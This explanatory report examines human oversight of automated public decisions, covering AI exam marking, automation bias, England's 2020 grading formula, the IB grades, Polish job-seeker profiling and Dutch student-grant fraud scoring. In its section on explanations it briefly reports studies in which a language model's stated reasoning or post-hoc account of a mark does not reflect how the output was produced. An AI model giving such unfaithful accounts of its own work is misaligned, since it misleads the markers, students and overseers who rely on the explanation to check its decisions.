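# Human oversight and explanation of AI in student assessment and other high-stakes public decisions

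## How an AI output becomes a public decision, and where people can intervene

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an automated system, judges its outputs and can change or stop them. Schools, exam boards and public agencies use AI and older statistical systems to mark work, set grades, flag suspected cheating and select people for checks. They usually promise that a human reviews the result, and European Union law requires this for some of these uses. In practice, these reviews vary widely. One exam board may have a person mark every essay afresh, while another has someone read a small sample and reviews the rest only if someone complains.

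An AI output can be checked before it becomes a decision. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, Williamson (2026) separates the risk that a system produces a wrong output from the risk that the output takes effect, which depends on the checks in between. Williamson also reports a legal argument that the AI is the decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically, even if an employee formally signs it off. Data protection law has a related category, the solely automated decision, which is a decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. To be meaningfully involved, a reviewer must consider the case and be able to change the outcome, so a formal sign-off is not enough.

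### One exam script, from scan to appeal

In an imaginary case, a student handwrites a history essay that a senior examiner would give 14 marks out of 20. The exam board scans the essay, and software converts the handwriting into digital text but garbles one paragraph. The text then goes to an automated scoring engine, software that marks written answers and has usually been trained on answers marked by people. The engine turns the text into numbers and outputs a mark of 11. The board adds the 11 to the student's other marks, compares the total with the grade boundaries and publishes a grade. If the total is just below a boundary, the three missing marks lower the student's grade.

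A marker could score the essay independently, without seeing the engine's 11. ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL English test, has both an AI model and a person evaluate every response, and calls in a second person if they disagree. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe a "check score" version for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, in which the human score stands if the machine's score is close to it. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

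The rule for combining marks matters as much as the second reading. Suppose the board tolerates gaps of up to three marks, and the human gives the history essay 14 while the engine gives it 11. Under the check-score rule, the student gets 14 and the engine's error doesn't affect the result. Williamson also lists a rule that averages the two marks, which would give the student 12.5 with no further review. Neither rule catches an error that the human and the engine share. An engine can learn the biases of the people whose marks it was trained on, and if it and the human marker undervalue the same kind of answer, their marks will show no discrepancy.

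The marker could see the essay and the AI's mark of 11 together, then confirm or correct the mark. Williamson points out that this saves no work if a human really reviews every script, and that it invites uncritical review. People may also be worse at checking a piece of work than at doing it themselves, particularly when most of what they check is correct and the procedure lets them skip the thinking. A marker who skims the essay and finds 11 believable will miss the garbled paragraph, which they would find by comparing the scan with the converted text. This arrangement is therefore likely to stop absurd marks more often than plausible wrong ones.

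Many boards would rather pay for a read-behind, in which a human re-marks a sample of machine-marked answers as a quality check. With a random sample of one script in ten, the history essay has a nine-in-ten chance of going unread. Faults that affect many scripts are much easier to find. If the handwriting software garbled 50 essays, the chance of the sample missing all of them is about 0.5% (0.9^50), though the second reader must still recognise that the mark is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, objects in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect, and that people outside the sample may be affected by errors nobody sees. It recommends heavier sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

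A wrong mark in the sample also means that other marks may be wrong. If the board can trace the mark to the garbled paragraph, it can search for other garbled scripts and re-mark those. If it cannot explain why the engine gave 11, it does not know which other students the fault affected, and Williamson asks whether humans would then have to re-mark everything.

In another design, the engine marks most answers and a human takes over the flagged ones, such as very unusual answers or those with a low confidence score. This directs human effort to where errors are likely, but misses any errors that don't trigger a flag. Confidence scores are a weak trigger because, as Williamson notes, a language model's built-in probabilities concern which word is likely to come next and are little guide to whether the content is accurate. The EDPS adds that a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed,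 unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over. The design can also be unfair. Humans and engines apply slightly different criteria in practice, so two equally good essays can get different marks if only one goes to a human.

Specialists can also monitor the average mark across the whole exam, the spread of marks, and the gap between machine and human marks for different groups of students. ETS, for instance, runs periodic or continual checks for unfairness and for drift, a gradual change in how the engine scores. This monitoring can reveal that an engine marks more harshly than it did last year or marks one group down, but not that one student's 11 should have been a 14. Williamson leaves open whether such monitoring counts as human review. It can hardly be meaningful involvement in an individual student's result, since nobody has considered the essay.

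The last chance to intervene comes after marks are published, when a student can appeal and ask for rescoring, a new marking of the answer. Contestation, a challenge by an affected person that has a real chance of changing the decision, can catch an error that every earlier check missed. But it depends on the student suspecting an error, and students whose marks are too high have no reason to complain. The EDPS also values appeals as information, because a pattern among them can reveal a blind spot that auditors overlooked. The board needs to look for such patterns as well as settle each case.

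### Automation bias, anchoring and the opposite error

Several of these arrangements depend on a person disagreeing with a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers call the first an error of commission, as when the marker reads an essay that deserves 14, sees the software's 11 and confirms it. The second is an error of omission, as when the software gives no warning about the garbled paragraph and so the marker never opens the scan. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both forms in aviation and monitoring work, and finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

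*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier studies, found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Training that goes beyond telling people to be careful may still reduce it. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced system failures during their training showed less of the bias afterwards. The bias is hard to prevent partly because it grows out of sensible behaviour. It is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks when a system is reliable, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out, and carelessness becomes a habit if nothing goes wrong for a while.

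Anchoring occurs when a number people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. An 11 in the margin can anchor a marker whether it came from a colleague or an engine, even if the marker reads every line conscientiously. According to Sterz and colleagues, an anchor makes people selectively aware of information that fits it. A marker who has seen the 11 notices the essay's weaknesses more readily than its strengths.

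The obvious remedy is to have the marker commit to a mark before seeing the machine's. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 study of language models that use software-checking tools, summarises research in which this step reduced people's over-reliance. Sterz and colleagues mention that people like a system less when it forces them to think first. The same logic applies when two people check each other. The EDPS describes two forms of this "four-eyes principle". A second reviewer can confirm or challenge the first one's decision, which suits cases that leave time for deliberation, or both can judge at the same time without knowing the other's view. Only simultaneous judging prevents one reviewer's decision from influencing the other's.

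People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Human factors researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* names false alarms as a frequent cause. A marker who has seen the engine fail on a few poems may start to change its correct marks on history essays. The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that human reviewers change, is therefore weak evidence by itself of how well they review. Suppose an engine gets 50 marks wrong in 1,000. A reviewer who corrects those 50 has an override rate of 5 per cent, and so does a reviewer who changes 50 correct marks and leaves all the wrong ones in place. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but to judge whether the officers were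 too trusting, we would need to know how often the system was right.

### Interpretable models, explanations and reasons

Demands that an AI system be "explainable" conflate things that serve different people. A model is interpretable if a person can directly follow how it gets from input to output. Williamson gives the example of a simple statistical model that combines a few chosen features, such as vocabulary and the length of the answer. A trained person can see how much each feature adds to the mark, but the features may still be a bad basis for marking. For example, length can improve the match with human marks even though the exam should not reward it.

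A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output, generated after the output by a separate method or by the model itself. One method estimates which words in the essay most affected the mark. A language model can also write a paragraph about why the essay earned 11. Either account may misdescribe how the output was produced. Williamson cites studies in which the reasoning steps that models generated did not necessarily reflect the process that produced the answer. An explanation such as "The use of evidence is thin" may convince the student and the marker even when the real cause of the mark was a garbled paragraph.

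The reasons owed to the person affected are different again. The EDPS writes that organisations using such systems must give people explanations sufficient to understand, review and challenge the decision. A student would need to know which criteria in the mark scheme the essay failed to meet, where in the essay this shows, and how to appeal. A table of feature weights provides none of this. Williamson notes that human markers cannot give a complete and faithful account of their own thinking either. But they can say "there is no counter-argument", and anyone with the essay can check whether that is true.

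Explanations do not reliably help the reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking the mark on a history essay takes nearly as much work as marking it, so a fluent explanation beside the AI's mark may reassure the marker more than it helps them find an error.

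### What oversight must consist of to work

Laws and guidelines often use "meaningful" and "effective" oversight interchangeably, but the EDPS defines them separately. Meaningful oversight is "active involvement" that makes the system's decisions better, and not just a formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight is "human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", in particular by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions more reliable and accountable. The definitions overlap, since better decisions are already an outcome, and Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. The distinction is still useful if "meaningful" means that a person truly considered the case and "effective" means that this did some good. In that sense, a marker who reads each essay carefully and has full authority to change the mark, but misses every error,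 provides meaningful but ineffective oversight.

Sterz and colleagues, a team from philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if four conditions hold. This report uses those conditions to assess the cases in the following sections.

The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A marker has this power if they can replace the 11 with a 14 and the 14 then counts towards the grade. If their corrections go into a comment box that nobody opens, they have what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Sterz and colleagues do not require the overseer to control the software itself. For a system that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report the problem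 to the supplier.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. The marker of the history essay needs the original scan, the mark scheme, knowledge of history and some idea of where the engine tends to fail. Even an excellent historian could only guess if given just the 11 and a confidence score. The marker also needs time, because nobody can read the scan properly in twenty seconds.

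Self-control here means that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion and monotony undermine it. A marker on the three-hundredth essay of the day may be unable to keep paying attention, however willing, when nearly all the essays so far have been marked correctly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the design of oversight jobs, therefore stresses stimulating work and autonomy. The EDPS calls this condition "agency" and describes it as being able to override the system when appropriate, which is close to causal power. The original definition is more useful for marking because it distinguishes a marker who is too tired to change the 11 from one who is not allowed to.

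Finally, fitting intentions means that the person wants to do what the role requires. The most obvious failure is ill will, as when a racist overseer of university admissions overturns high rankings of applicants of colour. Ordinary incentives can have a similar effect. A marker paid per script loses money by stopping to think, and one who must write a report only when changing a mark has a reason to confirm it. A manager responsible for both fair marks and publishing results on time has conflicting roles.

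Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the risk. A board that denies its markers the scan, the time or the authority to change a mark therefore cannot fairly blame them for the errors they let through. The EDPS likewise warns against using the human reviewer as a scapegoat for a badly designed process.

The conditions are matters of degree, and the framework leaves open by design how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in a given setting. This makes it hard to apply from a description alone, because a marker may have every document on the screen and still not know enough to spot a wrong mark. Testing reviewers is one way to find out whether they can spot errors. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how testing programmes mix answers already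 scored by experts into a human marker's pile, and use the results to decide whether to retrain the marker or rescore the work. Airport security similarly projects fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage, an example the EDPS recommends for keeping reviewers alert. An exam board could add essays with deliberately wrong machine marks to the review queue and count how many the reviewers correct.

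## England's exam grades of 2020: a published formula that students could not challenge

In March 2020, the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. Exam boards still had to grade the students, including about 275,000 taking A levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, told the boards to use a statistical formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. The formula did not use machine learning; Ofqual chose every step, and anyone with the data could have repeated the calculation in a spreadsheet. Ofqual published the full method on the day A-level students got their results. Four days later, Ofqual and the government abandoned the formula's grades.

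### From a school's past results to a student's grade

For each subject, schools sent the exam boards a prediction of the grade each student would most likely have got in the exam, and a ranking of all their students from strongest to weakest. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), schools ranked students because teachers are better at comparing students with each other than at predicting their grades. In the research Ofqual cites, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low.

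For A levels, the boards started from the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. They then adjusted for prior attainment, which here meant students' average results in their GCSEs, the exams at 16. To do this, they sorted students across the country into ten bands by GCSE average and worked out how often past students in each band had got each A-level grade. In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, the highest grade, compared with 0.5% in the fifth band. The boards used these rates to calculate the results they would expect from the school's past students and from its current ones. If the current students' expected results were better, the boards raised the school's predicted results. For each grade, the calculation was:

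P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better, while q and p are the expected shares for current and past students. The factor r reduces the adjustment when the boards could not find GCSE results for everyone. P is the share of this year's class that should get the grade or better. The formula used GCSE results only to describe the class as a whole, so a student's excellent GCSEs slightly improved the prediction for the whole class but gave that student no priority for the better grade.

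The boards then applied the teachers' ranking, so if P implied three A*s, the top three students got them. Finally, they gave each student a notional mark based on their position within their grade, and set national grade boundaries to keep each subject's overall results close to a national prediction. This could move students near a boundary up or down. Pearson, one of the exam boards, told schools in *Understanding how grades will be awarded in summer 2020* (2020) that grades might change but the order of students would not.

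Past results are a poor guide for small classes, so Ofqual treated them differently. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the current and past numbers of students, 2 / (1/current + 1/past), which stays low if either number is low. If the size was below 5, students got the grades their teachers had predicted. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the formula on a sliding scale, and above 15 they used only the formula. A class of three with nine past students had a size of 4.5, so its students got their teachers' grades. A class of eight with 24 past students had a size of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%.

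### Why one student in a class of 20 had to fail

Suppose a school has 20 students taking A-level history, and 3 of its 60 students in the previous three years failed. The harmonic mean of 20 and 60 is 30, so the teachers' predicted grades don't count. If this year's students have GCSE results similar to those of earlier years, the formula makes no adjustment. It predicts that 95% of the class, or 19 students, will pass, so the student ranked 20th fails.

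The student's grade would be the same even if the teachers had predicted a C or all 20 students would have passed the exam. The student's work affects the grade only through the ranking, and if they had worked harder and overtaken the student in 19th place, that classmate would have failed instead. For all 20 to pass at this stage, the predicted pass rate would have to reach 97.5%, halfway between 19 passes and 20. The national adjustment could still give the student a pass, but only by lowering the pass boundary by half the width of a grade. In Ofqual's own worked example, the last of 35 students fails even though the class has better GCSE results than its predecessors.

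The formula also limited the best students' grades. Suppose nobody at the school had got an A* in those three years, and this year's class of 20 differs from earlier ones only in having one more student in the top GCSE band and one fewer in the fifth. With Ofqual's illustrative rates, this raises the predicted share of A*s by only 1.8 percentage points (36.1 minus 0.5, divided by 20). The top student needs 2.5 points, equivalent to half a student in a class of 20, to get an A*. They therefore start with an A at best, and can get an A* only if the national adjustment lifts them over the boundary.

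### Ofqual's reasons for adjusting teachers' grades

The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools and keep their distribution similar to earlier years. Ofqual also had evidence that teachers' predictions were too generous. Under those predictions, 13.9% of A-level entries would have received an A*, up from 7.7% in 2019, and about 65% would have received a B or better, up from 51.1%. In interviews, almost all teachers told Ofqual that they had predicted how students would do on a good day. That may be reasonable for any one student, but some students have a bad day in a real exam.

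Ofqual's other main reason was fairness between schools. Teachers had received no common training in making these predictions, and some schools were more generous than others. If the boards had accepted every prediction, a student with cautious teachers could have lost a university place to an equally good student with generous ones.

The evidence for the first reason is strong. When students eventually received their teachers' grades, there was "a boom in top marks", according to the BBC's *Boris Johnson 'chose NHS over children', ex-minister tells Covid inquiry*. But Ofqual could know that teachers were too generous overall without knowing which predictions were too high, so it had to use the school's past results to decide how many grades to lower and the ranking to decide whose.

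The argument that the formula treated schools fairly is weaker, because it removed the generosity of teachers' grades in large classes but left it in small ones. About 72% of the schools entering students for Latin had small enough numbers to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of students getting an A* in Latin was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In psychology, where only 8% of schools had such small numbers, the gap was 0.2 points. Ofqual had expected something like this and considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but decided that those students should not get lower grades because of generous grading elsewhere. Students in larger classes were still at a disadvantage when competing with students from small classes for the same university places.

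Ofqual's figures by type of school show the share of A-level grades that were A or A*:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective secondary | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

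Independent schools tend to have small classes and colleges large ones, so the rule for small classes probably explains part of the difference, but may not explain all of it. Results by type of school also vary in normal years, and the independent schools' share had fallen by 1.9 points in 2019. Ofqual's separate analysis of students' backgrounds found no evidence that the grading process had introduced bias.

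Ofqual had tested the formula by using it to predict the 2019 results retrospectively. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. Ofqual considered this accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. However, Ofqual assumed in its tests that teachers had ranked their students correctly. *Making grades as fair as they can be* (Ofqual, 2020) warned schools that the exam boards had no means of checking the rankings in 2020. One grade is also a wide margin when a university offer can depend on it. And a wrong prediction could not be corrected as a marking error can, by having another examiner reread the script, because students had no scripts in 2020.

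### From results day to withdrawal

A-level students received their results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers' predictions, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. About 25,000 were lower by two or more grades. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the prediction, and that the national share of As and A*s had risen by 2.4 percentage points. Nationally, the results were those of a fairly normal year, but that was little comfort to students who had missed a university offer by one grade.

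There had been warnings, including a similar row in Scotland the week before. Jon Coles, the head of a large group of schools, later told the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic that he had warned the education secretary of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles recalled the education secretary replying that Coles might be right but that it was too late to do anything, according to Tes, an education magazine. The education secretary told the inquiry that he did not remember saying this, but the BBC reported that he admitted having known in advance that some students would not get the grades they deserved.

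On 14 August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, to review the grading models. On 17 August, Ofqual and the education secretary announced that students would receive their teachers' predicted grades, or the calculated grade if it was higher. The same applied to GCSE students, whose results were due three days later. The watchdog then agreed to a review and found in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that all four UK countries had used broadly similar methods. The Royal Statistical Society wrote in *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review* that the regulators had to abandon their models because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

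### Who could have intervened

Teachers knew the students best, which is much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. At least two teachers had to sign off each judgement, and the head of the school had to declare that the grades and rankings were correct. But teachers had no causal power once the grades and rankings were submitted, and they did not know exactly how the rankings would be used. In its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020), Ofqual promised full transparency but withheld the precise details of the model until results day. A teacher unsure which of two students to rank 19th and which 20th could not see that the choice would decide which of them failed.

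Exam board staff saw the calculated grades, but Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) obliged the boards to follow its rules for every result. In a normal year, senior examiners look at students' work before the boards set grade boundaries. In 2020 they had no work to look at, so an examiner who suspected that a grade was wrong would have had little evidence to check it against.

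Outsiders could advise Ofqual, but they could not themselves change the formula or a student's grade. Ofqual ran a public consultation, which drew 12,623 respondents, convened a panel of experts on assessment and statistics, and tested several versions of the formula with specialists from across the sector.

Ofqual and the education secretary could stop the process, but only by scrapping the formula for everyone. They also had reasons to keep it. Ofqual (2025) told the pandemic inquiry that its legal duties to maintain standards and to promote public confidence can conflict. When maintaining standards leads to results the public dislikes, Ofqual sees its role as explaining those results. This is a sensible attitude to complaints that an exam was too hard, since giving way to them would erode standards. In 2020, though, this attitude made it easier to treat complaints about wrong grades as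 a failure to understand the system. It is doubtful whether the people who could intervene had what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

### Why publishing the formula was not enough

Normally, a student who thinks a grade is wrong can ask for a review and then appeal. In 2020, students could not appeal against their teachers' predictions or rankings. A school could appeal on a student's behalf if, for example, the exam board had used the wrong data or misapplied the procedure. Ofqual also offered autumn exams to anyone unhappy with their grade. Students could earn a new grade in these exams but could not use them to show that the original was wrong, and the exams came too late for many who wanted to start university that year.

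The student in 20th place could read the whole method in Ofqual's report of more than 300 pages. To check the result, they would also need the school's past grades, their classmates' GCSE results, the ranking and the national boundaries. Repeating the calculation with all of these would confirm that they had failed. Their actual complaint was that their work deserved a C, but no number in the formula represented whether it did. An appeal claiming that the board had made a mistake would fail because the board had applied the formula correctly.

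Because the formula was an interpretable model, people could check whether the boards had followed the procedure and debate whether it was a good one. To contest an individual grade, a student also needed a way to present evidence about their own work to someone who had to consider it and could change the grade.

Publishing the formula did help critics of the system as a whole, who could use it to explain why one student in a class had to fail and why small classes did better. But Ofqual released it on the same day as the grades. AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) quotes Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, blaming a "lack of transparency around the process" for distressing thousands of students. If Ofqual had published the precise method before schools submitted their rankings, outsiders would have had at least two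 months to find its faults. Some schools might have used that time to game the formula, although they probably could not have gained much from the ranking alone, which only redistributes grades among their own students.

### The dispute over automation

European data protection law, which the UK still applied in 2020, restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people. Ofqual maintained that its model did not make such decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part in producing the grades. This argument has some force, because teachers considered each student individually and a different ranking would have given the student in 20th place a pass.

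Teachers made their judgements before the grades were calculated and could not correct the results afterwards. Supplying the inputs to a formula does not make its result a human decision, just as a clerk who types in an applicant's details does not decide their credit score. Exam board staff became involved after the calculation, but they had no work to assess and no discretion to depart from the formula. For students in large classes, nobody could both consider the student's case and change the grade, so there was no meaningful human involvement in the result. There was for students in the smallest classes, because their teachers chose the grades. A teacher could therefore have decided one student's grade while the formula determined another's in the same subject, solely because their classes differed in size.

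### The International Baccalaureate and the Norwegian regulator

The International Baccalaureate (IB), a Swiss-based organisation that offers courses in about 150 countries, also cancelled its exams in 2020. It calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and data about each school's past results. Unlike Ofqual, it declined to publish its model. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the IB insisted, against the opinion of experts, that the model was not an algorithm.

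Students and parents in Norway complained to their government, and the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) asked the IB to explain how it had graded the students. On 8 August, Norway's data protection authority issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo its final grades, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) reports that the authority objected to the use of "school context" and "historical data" and gave the IB until 21 August to respond. By 17 August, the IB had adjusted its results and promised that no student would get a lower grade than before. This was possibly a response to the Norwegian investigation, according to the law blog Information Rights and Wrongs, but the IB was also facing wider complaints.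 The blog noted that the UK's data protection regulator had apparently not commented on what the Norwegian decision meant for British IB students.

The Norwegian authority treated a grade as personal data that an organisation can be required to correct, so it could question the basis of the grade as well as the arithmetic. England's appeal rules gave students no such route. Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international affairs, said in remarks published with the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR* that the IB had confined students to a segment based on their school's history "even though all students are different". He called this unfair to hard-working students who lost educational opportunities as a result. His objection applies whether or not the model is secret and however many people helped run it. It would apply equally to the English student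 in 20th place, who failed because 3 of the school's 60 earlier students had.

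## Officials who act on risk scores: job seekers in Poland and student grants in the Netherlands

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups. A clerk who disagreed with the result could choose another group, whereas in England in 2020 nobody who knew a student's work could change the calculated grade. An early count found that clerks changed the group in fewer than one case in a hundred. In the Netherlands, the student finance agency DUO used a risk score to help choose students for fraud checks, and the steps that followed the score seem to have made the selection more unfair.

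### Three profiles for the unemployed

Polish job centres could not help everyone who registered, so the labour ministry introduced a scoring system to decide which help each person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes the system's 24 questions. The software answered eight of them, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, from existing records, and a clerk answered the other 16 after an interview. Each answer earned points towards two totals, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", which together determined the person's profile.

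People in the first profile seemed able to find work soon and could get a limited range of help, including money to start a business. Those in the second could apply for the widest range. The third profile was for people with the poorest prospects, about a third of the unemployed. They were excluded from the regular programmes, and few offices ran the special programmes meant for them, so people who needed a lot of help could lose access to it. *Poland*, an article by the research group AlgorithmWatch, mentions chronic disease, disability and addiction as typical problems in this group.

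The ministry advised clerks to hide the questionnaire and its answer options, so that people could not pick answers to get a particular profile. The clerk asked an open question, such as what the person was ready to do to improve their chances, and ticked the options that seemed to fit. Someone might accept a long commute for a good wage but not for a poor one, and the clerk had to decide whether that counted as a yes. The 22 options for what made it hard to find work included neither homelessness nor a criminal record. One clerk ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if she thought their only problem was that they had no address.

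### Why clerks rarely changed a profile

To change a profile, a clerk had to type a justification. The software recorded every change, and a message highlighted in green reminded the clerk of this. The ministry's handbook allowed a change when a person's attitude did not match their answers. This rule directed clerks much more towards people who might be gaming the questions than towards people whom the questions described badly.

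According to a 2015 ministry report cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The two researchers later gave a looser figure of below 4%. The ministry also reported that 49.3% of clerks had done so at least once, so about half evidently knew how to change a profile but rarely did.

AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change to the computer's profile. Accepting the profile required no explanation. The EDPS says more generally that people may leave an output unchanged because they fear consequences if they override it and it turns out to have been right.

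In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. At that speed, a clerk could hardly learn enough about a person to notice if the profile was wrong. The clerks had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but little epistemic access.

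The clerks' incentives were poor too. Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. In *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, a retrospective on the scheme, Flaszyńska (2020) writes that this drew staff towards clients who were easy to place. A clerk who moved someone with serious problems from the third profile to the second might have given the office a harder case and worse placement figures.

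Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. From the statistics alone, this looks like automation bias. Some clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. One clerk's office, for example, made sure that homeless people were assigned to the third profile whatever their answers would have produced. If a clerk does this by choosing suitable answers, no override appears in the log.

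*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) uses the Polish system to argue that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the context in which they work. The study combines several methods and identifies four kinds of influence on how clerks oversee an algorithm: policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. Training clerks to distrust the computer would therefore change little if they already distrust it but have four minutes per person and must justify every correction in writing.

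### What an override rate can prove

Suppose the Polish software assigned the wrong profile in 10% of cases. Among 10,000 people there would be 1,000 errors, and at a rate of 0.58% the clerks would change 58 profiles. Even if every change corrected an error, 942 errors would remain. In general:

share of errors corrected ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

Here, that gives a ceiling of 5.8%, but the ceiling would be 40% if the true override rate were as high as 4%.

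If the software had been wrong in only 0.5% of cases, 50 of the 10,000 people would have been given the wrong profile. The clerks' 58 changes could have corrected all 50 errors, and the other eight would have been unnecessary. But if the clerks had changed only correct profiles, like the exam marker who changes only correct marks, the same 58 changes would have raised the number of wrong profiles from 50 to 108.

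Clerks overrode 58 in every 10,000 profiles, so their overrides could have raised or lowered the number of wrong profiles by at most 58 in 10,000, however good or bad the software was. This supports an EDPS recommendation that where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously. However, clerks also influenced the profiles through the answers they ticked, and nobody knows how often this made the profiles more or less accurate.

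Judging how well the clerks did requires an independent measure of the software's errors. For example, experienced counsellors could interview a random sample of people at length without seeing the computer's result. They would also need to agree on what makes a profile correct, and the scheme provided no clear standard. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded that the ministry had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis, and that the data about the unemployed were unreliable.

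Later employment would be a misleading test of the software's predictions. Flaszyńska reports that most people in the third profile were still on the registers after their help had ended. The profile had also excluded them from the regular programmes, which may have contributed to this result, so an official could be wrong to take it as evidence that the software had identified the hardest cases.

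### How the Polish scheme ended

Unemployed people could do little to correct mistakes themselves. They could not see which answers the clerk had ticked, and one man told the researchers that he didn't know which profile he had, or even what the profiles were. There was no separate appeal. Anyone who refused to be profiled could lose their registration as unemployed, and many people registered mainly for the health insurance that came with it.

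In December 2016, Poland's human rights commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal. The government replied that anyone could ask the job centre to redo their profile, and that an appeal body would have to assess a conversation nobody had recorded. The lack of a record does make appeals difficult, but that is at least as good a reason to record the conversations as to deny appeals.

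In its unanimous judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the Trybunał Konstytucyjny held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. But it struck down the provision that let the minister set the rules for profiling by regulation, with effect 12 months after publication. The commissioner had argued that rules on collecting personal data belong in an act of parliament. The scheme therefore lost its legal basis because the minister had written its rules, regardless of how well the clerks reviewed the profiles.

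In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% answered that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Parliament abolished the profiles in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning them on 15 June. According to Flaszyńska, the ministry kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and did not change how its two scales are scored. A clerk can still use it to structure an interview, but the result no longer rules out any kind of help.

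### How DUO scored students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home, which gives some a reason to register at an address where they do not live. DUO used a simple rule-based algorithm to look for such cases from 2012 to 2023, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The algorithm scored students on their type of education, age and distance to their parents' address. Van Huffelen and Dijkgraaf (2024), the responsible members of the government, confirmed in answers to parliament that vocational students received the highest risk factor for education and university students the lowest.

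Criteria that sound neutral, as each of these does, can disadvantage a group whose members meet them more often. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, and the Dutch data protection authority found that it had happened here. The trade magazine Computable reports that students with a non-European migration background scored higher on the criteria, so DUO selected them for checks more often. The distance rule has an obvious rationale, since a student registered near their parents may well still live with them, but the authority saw no objective justification for the criteria and concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful. In *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024), Amnesty International objects that the system also singled out vocational students.

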